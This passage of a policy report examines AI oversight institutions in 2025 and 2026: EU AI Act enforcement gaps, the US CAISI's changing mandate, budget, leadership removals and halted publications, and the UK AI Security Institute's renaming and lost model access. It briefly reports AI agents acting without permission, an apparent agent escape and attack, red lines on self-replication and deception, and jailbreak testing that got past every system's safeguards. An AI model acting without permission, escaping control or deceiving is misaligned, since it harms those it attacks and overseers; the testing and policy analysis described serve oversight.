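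If the lawyers are right, the Act has a gap at the stage when developers run some of their most dangerous experiments. The gap already existed in 2024, so governments did not create it by weakening the rules later. The official's reading would close only part of it, because the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but could not demand to inspect an unreleased model's test environment beforehand, as long as the rules do not apply during testing.

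The timing of the attack on Hugging Face is another obstacle to a fine. The attack took place in July 2026, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct that was not punishable at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining the companies over anything they did or failed to do from 2 August onwards. According to KultureGeek, it wants to know, among other things, how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

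## The US institute: mandate, money and independence

The American institute has no legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office, which has few people to use them. Its influence depends on the tasks the Commerce Department gives it, its budget, and whether developers and the White House listen to it. Between January 2025 and December 2026, the government renamed the institute twice and rewrote its tasks but kept its regular budget at $10 million a year. According to several accounts, mostly from unnamed officials, the White House also tightened its control over who led the institute and what it could publish.

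### From safety to standards and innovation

Besides its work on tests and standards, the institute was originally supposed to write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content, preventing discrimination by algorithms and protecting privacy.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department set out the center's new tasks in a statement that day.

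| Subject | Institute's task in 2023 and 2024 | CAISI's task from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Test them by voluntary agreement | Test them by voluntary agreement |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable" risks |
| Guidance on AI-generated content, discrimination and privacy | Included | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Compare them with American models and look for back doors and foreign influence |
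| Foreign regulation | Not listed | Represent American interests against burdensome rules abroad |
| Industry | Work with companies on research and testing | Serve as companies' main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research |

The work on national security risks changed least. The institute's published tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, much as CAISI's mandate does. The institute had also planned to address discrimination, but those tests did not cover it. A job applicant ranked by an AI tool therefore lost guidance that the government had promised, but little that the institute was already doing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks, which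 made it less likely that others at the agency would fill the gap.

The department's list of demonstrable risks did not mention loss of control over a model, although the words "such as" left room for it. In mid-October 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their AI agents had acted without permission, NIST and two federal security agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to such incidents during training and evaluation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive, objects that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents and offers little to those the agents attack. The criticism is fair, but the guidance shows that NIST has still worked on loss of control under its narrower mandate.

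CAISI also took on a new task, evaluating foreign models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek's less capable and much easier to misuse. American companies can use such findings when choosing a model, but the findings also suit a government that wants customers to buy American, so readers have more reason than before to check how CAISI chose its tests.

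The instruction to resist foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with testing. If CAISI found that a developer's voluntary safeguards did not work, the finding would strengthen the case for binding rules like the EU's, which CAISI is also supposed to help keep from applying to American companies. Nothing suggests that this conflict, which the original institute did not have, has changed a test result.

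CAISI also took on work to promote the use of AI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, set out three lines of work on AI agents: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. The agency wanted people to trust agents enough to adopt them, and it planned meetings, starting in April, about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. It also spoke of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST has traditionally worked on industry-led standards, and research on the security of agents serves the public as well as companies. However, CAISI's small staff will have less time for testing if it spends time on barriers to adoption.

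The new mandate also affected CAISI's agreements with developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which terms had changed. The new agreements support testing in classified settings, whereas the June 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge about weapons but makes the results harder to publish.

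The institute's second renaming, unlike the one in June 2025, looks purely symbolic. In September 2026 President Trump signed a directive telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST uses the new name but has not announced new tasks to go with it.

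### Ten million dollars and a loan

In February 2025 the institute seemed likely to lose many of its staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month, and Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation. The institute was especially exposed because it had started hiring only a year earlier. NIST then dismissed only several dozen of them, and the institute survived. Paul Christiano, its best-known researcher, was still its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026.

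Its regular funding did not fall either. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget therefore shrank only through inflation. But NIST had asked for much more in fiscal 2025, and the models CAISI has to test became far more capable over those three years.

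AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million, a little more than a sixth of UK AISI's, because it includes a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. When it runs out, CAISI's annual funding will fall by a third unless Congress makes up the difference, so the loan is poorly suited to hiring permanent staff.

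The number of staff is less certain. The institute had about a dozen employees in October 2024, and AP reports departures since then but gives no number. Transformer reports only that UK AISI employs more than three times as many people. The budget sets a rough upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts.

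Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test advanced models earn far more in the private sector, and that he wanted to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty". CAISI fits the definition of an under-resourced body because its shortfall has lasted three budget years and the administration acknowledges it.

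With these resources, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. The total appears to include tests of models already on the market, but NIST gave no breakdown. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which let testers see more of what a model can do. Experts from other agencies took part through a joint group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so CAISI's headcount understates the number of people working on its tests. According to Transformer, CAISI's staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

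It is harder to judge how much the tests found. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The difference in resources may explain this. But developers choose what these documents include, and they might never mention a weakness that CAISI found in a classified setting.

CAISI also stretches its budget by working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October by Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem measures both the quality of a model's answers and how well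 it decides when to give them. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified that a question might be dangerous, and their refusals did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

The arrangement began in February 2025 as a joint research agreement. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale provided much of the capacity to write and check the questions. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any field the government cared about. That would give CAISI far more tests than its own staff could write. But Scale benefits commercially if the government depends on its tests, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company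 in June 2025. If CAISI relied on Scale for most of its tests, it would need enough in-house experts to check them.

### Two directors in four months

The president's appointees can set CAISI's priorities and choose its head, so it was never legally independent. Its independence in practice depended mainly on NIST's reputation as a technical agency that stays out of politics.

In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House forced him out after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A Wall Street Journal article, also published in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that the White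 House abruptly asked him to resign and that some unnamed officials believed the feud with Anthropic was the reason.

The dispute with Anthropic seems a more likely reason for Burns's dismissal than a conflict of interest, although the evidence for this explanation is second-hand. A government could reasonably object to a director who had just left Anthropic overseeing tests of its models and those of its competitors. But the government knew Burns's career when it hired him, and he could have stayed out of decisions about his former employer. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI before he joined the institute. If the dispute was the reason, the White House dismissed the head of a body that tests Anthropic's models because of its own quarrel with the company, though not because of any test result.

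His successor, Chris Fall, confirmed his resignation in July after three months in the post. According to SAN, he was the third head the centre had lost in about a year. A resignation is weaker evidence of interference than a dismissal, and nobody has publicly linked his to a dispute over CAISI's work. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and AP reported that the head of NIST was also running the centre.

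The vacancy probably matters most in disputes within the government. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a marginal role in the decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, even though its staff seem to have tested one of them a few days earlier and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its capabilities. An acting director with a whole agency to run has less time to press CAISI's findings on cabinet members and presidential advisers.

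### What CAISI can publish

CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later in May. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take it down until the president completed an executive order on AI. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and the text survives on press-release sites. The removal mainly meant that the government stopped publicly acknowledging which developers had agreed to testing.

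In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that it would apply while the government carried out the new order. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that the order directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not deny any of this in her reply. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

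Five months later, the halt no longer looked temporary. AP reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI, but said the president had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

AP's description is too broad, because CAISI still publishes methods. On 24 November it requested comments, due by 22 February, on a draft guide to measuring how much help AI gives its users, for example in developing a weapon (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). DualChem, a month earlier, was also a joint product. In June CAISI stopped publishing findings on particular models. Outside researchers can therefore learn how CAISI thinks a model should be tested, but not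 how the latest OpenAI model performed in CAISI's tests.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. UK AISI has also withheld sensitive results. But CAISI can remove sensitive details from a report without withholding every report. Developers publish long descriptions of their models' dangerous capabilities, including results from outside testers. Without CAISI's assessments, the public has to rely more on what companies choose to disclose, which is the problem the first institutes were founded to solve.

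The testing procedure is also hard to examine. CAISI plays a part in the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, later wrote to the nonprofit declining to produce key documents.

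Testing itself appears to have continued. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and two sources told Transformer much the same later in the summer. These sources are unnamed, like those who described the halt, so anonymity is no reason to discount only one of the accounts.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the story and cites an unnamed White House official, who said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage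 CAISI. The White House and the Commerce Department could not immediately be reached for comment.

AP's report of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the October one differ on whether anyone has changed jobs, but they come from different kinds of source and both describe CAISI moving closer to the White House. The October account is also less likely to be a critic's exaggeration, because it came from a White House official who defended the plan. If the Commerce official's dates are right, the White House had a role in managing CAISI from about April, before the instruction to stop publishing.

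Supporters of the change argue that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's small part in the decision on Anthropic's exports supports their argument, because independence from political leaders does little good if nobody acts on the institute's findings. Closeness to those leaders also need not compromise a testing body. For example, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

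Critics told AP that officials might alter CAISI's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. No report so far alleges that anyone has changed a finding. The interests of Kratsios and Cairncross also don't always match those of developers. Cairncross, for example, pushed for security to play a larger part in evaluations, which could delay a company's release. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and asked policymakers to increase its funding. A developer may well prefer testers who work by agreement to security officials who might try to hold back its model.

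The more immediate risk is that officials will withhold test results that conflict with their decisions. Those who now reportedly oversee CAISI also help decide how the government treats particular models and companies. They can withhold results showing that a model they restricted poses little danger, or that a model they allowed poses a lot. Because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, neither Congress nor the public could easily tell. A director with a fixed term and a duty to publish would make withholding results harder, even if CAISI's staff worked in the White House.

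Secrecy may also narrow the range of risks that receive attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in private. He said this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's mandate lost similar subjects in June 2025, and closer supervision by security officials would make them harder to restore.

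### The bill to put CAISI into law

No statute defines CAISI's tasks or requires the government to keep it. The secretary of commerce could rewrite its mandate in a day, as Lutnick did in 2025, and a future secretary could close the institute. H.R. 9363, which Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in the last week of June 2026.

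The bill provides $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular budget but only a third more than it has with the loan. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment to that effect in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. According to Transformer's sources, the figure stayed low because House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The two explanations are compatible, and neither suggests that members opposed a larger budget in principle.

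Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan also drafted a much wider bill, the Great American AI Act. Because it would overrule some state laws on AI, it lost the support of most Democrats and has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its section on CAISI could return in a later bill.

| | CAISI in 2026 | H.R. 9363 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Decision of the Commerce Department | Statute | Statute |
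| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from the loan | $20 million a year | $100 million |
| Location | Within NIST | Within NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main role | Voluntary testing, research and standards | Much the same | Also licensing and overseeing private auditors of AI models |

The draft act would require the most advanced developers to hire a licensed auditor but would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would come close to regulating auditors, though it still would not regulate the models.

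The study required by H.R. 9363 would consider whether CAISI should become a separate office in the Commerce Department and whether it needs more authority. Two sources told Transformer that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about an American product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. But CAISI could publish even less often if it moved to a security department.

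H.R. 9363 would protect CAISI better from closure than from interference. With CAISI established in statute, a president would need Congress to abolish it, and more certain funding might help it attract staff. But the bill would only authorise $20 million, and Congress would still have to grant the money in a separate spending law each year. A statute alone would also not have kept Burns in his job or CAISI's assessments on its website. To do that, the law would have to limit the grounds for dismissing the director and require CAISI to publish its findings, with exceptions for sensitive details.

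The bill also leaves testing voluntary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Reportedly, neither the full House nor the Senate had voted on H.R. 9363 by early December 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

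## The UK institute and the international network

The British government removed the word "safety" from UK AISI's name and narrowed its stated remit almost four months before its American counterpart also lost the word. But UK AISI kept publishing its findings, and its budget appears to have grown. Its main weakness, which dates from 2023, is that it has no legal right to see a model before release. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt its access.

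### A narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

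The government presented this as a new focus but also denied that anything had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That fairly describes most of the institute's early testing, which concentrated on subjects such as chemistry and hacking. It is less accurate about the original remit, because the institute's founding paper had included bias and discrimination among the harms it would evaluate.

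Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" because the institute was turning away from bias and transparency, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute was more concerned about the partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw the government turning towards military and security uses of advanced AI, which bring serious risks of their own.

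Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, he pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Neither is a full replacement, because a scheme that helps a company make its recruitment software fairer does not test whether OpenAI's newest model discriminates. Kyle named no other body that would run such a test.

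The institute's remit stayed broad in other respects. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed within its remit. The American list of demonstrable risks, published that June, did not include loss of control. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download.

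On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate unit of Kyle's department negotiated it, but the department now had a commercial interest in a company whose models its own institute tested. There is no evidence that this affected a test result. The agreement did not guarantee the institute access, as the institute discovered 19 months later.

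### What the institute studied afterwards

The institute's published work changed less than its name. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the science and technology department (DSIT), summarises the findings. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40% over the same period. Models also helped people without expert training succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

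The institute also tests developers' safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. It reported that its testers took minutes to find one on one generation of models and several hours, roughly forty times as long, on a later one. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they examined. CAISI has published no findings of this kind about particular models since June 2026.

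Some of the research goes well beyond national security, narrowly defined. The AI Security Institute's website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. In a House of Lords debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, a minister said the institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against "clear red lines" such as self-replication and deception. If a model crossed one of these lines, the institute could warn its developer and ministers but could not order anyone to stop, so the phrase overstates the institute's authority.

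The new remit therefore dropped promised work on discrimination and added work on crime, while research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control continued. This is a real loss for people whom biased models treat unfairly, but a smaller one than the renaming suggested, because little of the institute's early testing had covered discrimination.

### Money, staff and standing

Transformer and AP give different budget ratios because only Transformer counts CAISI's temporary loan, but their comparisons imply similar budgets for UK AISI.

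| Comparison | CAISI's budget | Ratio | Implied UK AISI budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $15 million, loan included | Almost six | Just under $90 million |
| AP | $10 million, loan excluded | About eight | About $80 million |

At $1.30 to the pound, these figures equal £60 million to £70 million a year. In 2024 CSIS put the budget at about £50 million, so the institute's funding probably rose by at least a fifth before adjusting for inflation. All three figures are outside estimates. The rise is modest compared with the growth in what models can do.

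The growth in staff since 2024 is harder to measure because Transformer gives the institute's staff only as a multiple of CAISI's headcount, which is itself uncertain. The opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting leading technical specialists to government even though it pays less than private companies.

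UK AISI has as little legal protection from political interference as CAISI. It is a directorate of the science and technology department, and Kyle could change its remit with a speech. But the interference has been less visible than at CAISI. In September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which fitted its turn towards security. Henry de Zoete was director a year later.

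On 30 November 2026 the institute published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham told a committee of MPs the same day that the institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain. The institute can publish a warning to the head of government, so it has more freedom than CAISI currently does. But Burnham welcomed this warning and used it to support his own plans, so a report that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

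### Seventeen days without access

For most of its history, the institute could test an unreleased model as long as its developer agreed. As late as June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. De Zoete told a Commons committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. He also said that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

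On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

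| Model | Developer | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly withheld at US request |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly withheld at US request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Being tested by 12 October |

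The US has a case for asking for a short head start, but not for keeping an allied government's testers out until after release. An unreleased model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in US government systems, and officials might reasonably want to fix them before anyone else tries the model. But after release, outside testers can still find problems but can no longer persuade the developer to fix them before customers use the model.

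Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report. The interruption lasted at least 40 days for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had already come out on 1 September. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but his announcement did not list them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). It is unclear whether Washington had dropped its policy or finished its reviews. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

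The institute already depended on voluntary access before 2025, but that dependence has become more serious. The institute now needs the developer's agreement and, for at least some models, the US government's tolerance. Although it has regained access, its position is weaker than before.

The institute can test open models without anyone's permission. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models can therefore show roughly what the most advanced closed models could do half a year earlier, but that is too late to influence their release.

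Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. It could help British companies become trusted evaluators, for example by developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. It could also do more research on verification, or ways to check what AI systems and their developers are doing. Both are sensible uses of its expertise, but neither would let the government see a dangerous model before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff.

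### The missing bill

A legal right of access would need an act of Parliament. In November 2024 the government was already planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, and Kyle had promised that a consultation on legislation would open "shortly". More than a year after that promise, his department had still not held one, according to *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*, a PoliticsHome opinion piece by a parliamentarian who had repeatedly asked about it.

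Ministers gradually stopped promising a bill. In a written answer on the bill's progress in January 2026, Narayan said the government "does not speculate on legislation" planned for future sessions. In May he told the House of Commons that responsible development depended on the institute, a growing assurance industry, and regulation of AI at the point of use. On 16 July another minister told the House of Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to". Burnham became prime minister that month, and his government's 7 September AI update listed no frontier AI bill.

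The government argues that AI raises different problems in a hospital, a school and a bank, and that each sector's regulator understands its own field best. That is a good reason to let the medicines regulator deal with diagnostic software, but none of these regulators is responsible for a model that its developer has not yet sold to anyone.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The deadline for the government's reply passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives it little chance, because bills without government backing rarely become law.

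In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or prohibit a release. These powers would cover models still in development. How far the AI Act applies at that stage is disputed. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and decided for itself whether its models met it.

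The committee would keep the regulator separate from UK AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers might speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, and the institute could give its view of a model without having to defend a legal decision. But the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists unless the regulator relied on the institute's tests.

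Even a strong British law would have limits. Parliament could make testing a condition for selling a model in the UK, but if the US government then forbade a company to share the model, the company would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's law. Britain has no leading developer of its own, so its threat to close its market would be weaker than the EU's. Still, a company with a legal duty to submit its models for testing would find it harder to comply quietly with an informal American request to withhold them.

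The government has so far chosen narrower measures. On 12 October Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss of control and AI-driven attacks, including through a duty to report serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she also warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. In that case, an electricity company would have to report an attack by an escaped AI agent, but the developer that lost control of it would not.

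Burnham's plans are mainly international. He told MPs on 30 November that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that he wanted the group's members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Commons committee also favours an international agreement but does not want it to delay safeguards at home.

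The bill's disappearance is a case of drift. UK AISI lost no power that it had held, but as models became more capable, it continued without the promised powers, which it had described as critical. The disappearance does not fit the definition of delay very well, because the government never published the bill's content or set a date from which it would apply.

### A network without "safety" in its name

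At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

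All ten founding members were still listed, including the United States, whose own institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. The network's neutral name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. If so, removing "safety" helped the network keep the country whose companies build most of the leading models.

The network's purpose also became more technical. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first joint guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for independent evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model to show its full abilities, recording results and making them comparable. Comparability matters because two institutes can get different results from the same model if one allows it more computing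 time per answer. The guidance builds on an earlier NIST publication, so American work still influences the network.

But better testing methods are useful only if an institute has access to the models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, it shut out the institutes of every other member of the network. The network has no power to demand access, and its guidance does not cover when a developer should hold back a model.

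The other institutes have not retreated in the same way as the American one. Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024, shortly before the network's first meeting. The institute has since published an argument that evaluators should disclose as much as possible, except details that would help attackers or spoil the tests.

Singapore's institute, which also still has "safety" in its name, published advice on testing complete AI systems and not just the models inside them. France takes part through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, which published advice for evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. The French institute recommends starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and running quick tests before expensive ones. Japan and South Korea remain members, and the 2026 meeting took place in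 Seoul.

Publications and membership show that these governments had not closed their institutes or left the network, but are weak evidence of capacity. An institute can write good guidance without the staff or access to examine an unreleased model.

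## The pressures and the arguments

Governments that delayed or narrowed AI oversight in 2025 and 2026 were under pressure from several sides. Companies wanted more time and lighter rules, some EU member states supported them, and the Trump administration objected to European regulation of American firms. Supporters of the changes argued that companies and authorities were not ready for the rules, that regulation reduced investment in Europe, or that safety work would slow their country in a race with China.

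### Who asked for what

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that complex and overlapping digital rules held back young technology companies, but he also blamed a fragmented single market, scarce capital and expensive energy. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

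Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had made competitiveness the priority of her second term. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. In 2025 it proposed ten packages of amendments, in fields from the environment to defence. One of these packages included the AI Omnibus, so the Commission was looking for digital rules to simplify whether or not the AI standards were late.

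American pressure became public at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). He also complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept" (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*). Von der Leyen replied that AI had to be safe but promised to cut red tape (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

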